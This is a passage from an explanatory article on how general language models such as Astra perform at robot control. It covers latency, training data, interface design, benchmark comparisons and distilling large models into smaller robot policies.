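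Most simulators pause while the model computes, which hides the effects of slow decisions. Cai and colleagues therefore built a simulated flat in which time keeps passing. When Astra fried an egg there, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and by the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds had passed and the egg had charred. Speed was not the only problem. In another run, Astra left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it moved fruit.

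Astra is also too large to run on a robot, Williams reports. The robot has to send its pictures to a data centre and needs another way to act safely if the connection fails. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't "just take over everything" in robotics, because it is slow and doesn't react well to sudden changes. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

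Speed can improve, since RT-2's successors are much faster than it was. But developers gained that speed by training new models on robot data, which Astra's users currently avoid doing.

### How general the models are

Astra's results would be most surprising if it had learned to control robots without any robot data. But Vedder writes that it was the first publicly released model of its kind to be pretrained on both first-person human data and teleoperation. He cites a robot test by Robocurve, an outside evaluator, as evidence of what Astra can do, but gives no reference for what OpenAI trained it on.

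OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, summarises the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Robotics isn't on that list, but a company can train a model on robot data without advertising it, so the omission neither confirms nor refutes Vedder's claim.

Playground believes that AI companies are fine-tuning their models specifically for robots, though its evidence is indirect. Language models control robots by writing code, so a model's robot rating should depend on its coding ability, and across 21 models the two mostly rise together. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds of outscoring another model by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above its prediction, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close to its own. Playground acknowledges that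 its public results can't establish the cause of these differences.

Training in a related skill could produce the same pattern. Williams notes that OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra building 3D models of a house and a car transmission, and that this large improvement in spatial reasoning made people wonder about robots. A model that can place parts correctly in design software has probably learned something useful for placing a gripper.

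Anthropic has said that its models' progress in robotics did not come from a concerted effort in that area. It was describing tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than Fable 5.2, so the statement may not apply to the newest results.

Experiments with open models show that models can do at least simple robot control without being trained on robot actions. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model with no such training. They drew the gripper's coordinate axes onto the wrist camera's image and gave the model the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model wrote each movement as text, giving a direction, a distance in centimetres and a rotation in degrees.

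On six simple tasks, such as grasping a cucumber and closing a laptop, the general-purpose model succeeded about 79% of the time. π0.5 averaged about 44% after fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations per task, 76% after 30 and 97% after 50. General training and a good interface therefore did about as well as fine-tuning π0.5 on 30 demonstrations per task. But the method generally failed on harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg or folding a T-shirt in half.

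How OpenAI trained Astra matters for the robot data shortage. If general training is enough, computation will have substituted for robot data, robots will improve whenever language models do, and robotics companies can stop recording demonstrations. If OpenAI needed large amounts of teleoperation or first-person video, Astra is closer to a very large vision-language-action model, and companies will still have to collect such data. Sutton's argument could hold in either case.

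### Scale or a good interface

There is a strong case that a large general model has overtaken specialised robot learning. In the SenseTime study, one model controlled all eight physical robots with the same weights, without its users training it for any of them. Language models lead Playground's index and, even with the normal step limits, beat the best published policies on most of the SenseTime study's benchmarks. They reached these results within three months, while dedicated models kept improving at their usual pace.

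The opposing argument is that people built much of what makes these results possible. In several tests, changing the software around a language model made a large difference. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, Astra succeeded 53.2% of the time with one control program and no demonstrations. With Fan and colleagues' program, the same model reached 82.4%, ahead of the best dedicated model's 75.5%. In their program, a second agent examines failed attempts and writes advice for later ones, so practice replaces demonstrations.

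Cai and colleagues compared several interfaces directly on RoboDojo.

| Controller | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra setting joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 million |
| Astra setting gripper targets | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
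| Astra with those notes, reviewing π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

Astra did worse when it had to set the joint angles itself, so it can't yet fully replace inverse kinematics. The best result came from combining Astra with π0.5, a specialised policy that performed badly by itself, which suggests that robot-specific training is still useful. However, the result was just 5.8% when Astra only set goals for π0.5, so π0.5 needed closer supervision.

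These engineered parts differ in how much work they save. Inverse kinematics is as reusable as convolution, because it serves any task on any arm with known dimensions. Instructions for particular hands or objects are much less reusable. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed three out of three grasping attempts before a person wrote grasping routines for it, and succeeded in three out of three afterwards. If each new hand or object needs such routines, people will still have to engineer robots task by task.

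A language model may be able to write many of those routines itself. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an agent that combines several candidate programs into one solution. With only low-level building blocks, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. Astra wrote its own description of the Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled robot, from the manufacturer's documentation and tests of the robot's sensors. This fits Lorica's suggestion that more computation could produce more engineering.

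On balance, these results look like a success for scale in deciding what the robot should do and where its gripper should go. They are much weaker evidence about the lowest level of control, because nearly all of the systems leave that to conventional software or a specialised policy. Most of the comparisons are also with learned policies, so they don't show whether Astra would beat a system like TiPToP at picking and placing rigid objects. Astra might well do so, given its 17 successes in 18 attempts, but TiPToP would probably finish much sooner.

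### Turning slow models into faster policies

Developers can keep the large model out of the fastest decisions. On the physical humanoid, Astra chose arm positions and walking commands while existing controllers kept the robot balanced. It succeeded in two of three attempts to pick up an object and drop it elsewhere, and in all three attempts to turn, approach a target and stop. When Astra supervised π0.5 on RoboDojo, reviewing four movements at a time instead of one cut token use by 63% and slightly raised the success rate.

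Another option is to train a small model and run the robot without the large one. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter model on robot recordings, using the same action format as for their 27-billion-parameter model. They report that the small model is competitive with several vision-language-action models. A model of that size is much easier to run on a robot's own computer, but training it brings back the need for recordings.

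A large model could supply those recordings. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting language-model agents explore simulated tasks and using their successful attempts as training data. Guava, a system that Cai and colleagues cite, similarly trains a compact open model on the behaviour of larger ones. Latency matters much less when generating training data, because a simulator can pause for ten seconds before every movement and the small model learns only the movements. If token prices fall enough, a company could run thousands of simulations at once for far less than it would cost to employ thousands of teleoperators.

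A small robot policy that only copies Astra will probably fail at the tasks Astra fails at, because copying Astra doesn't improve it, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network improved the search it was copying. The policy could learn to place boxes from thousands of successful examples, but it would have no successful plug insertions to copy until Astra, a person or reinforcement learning produced some.
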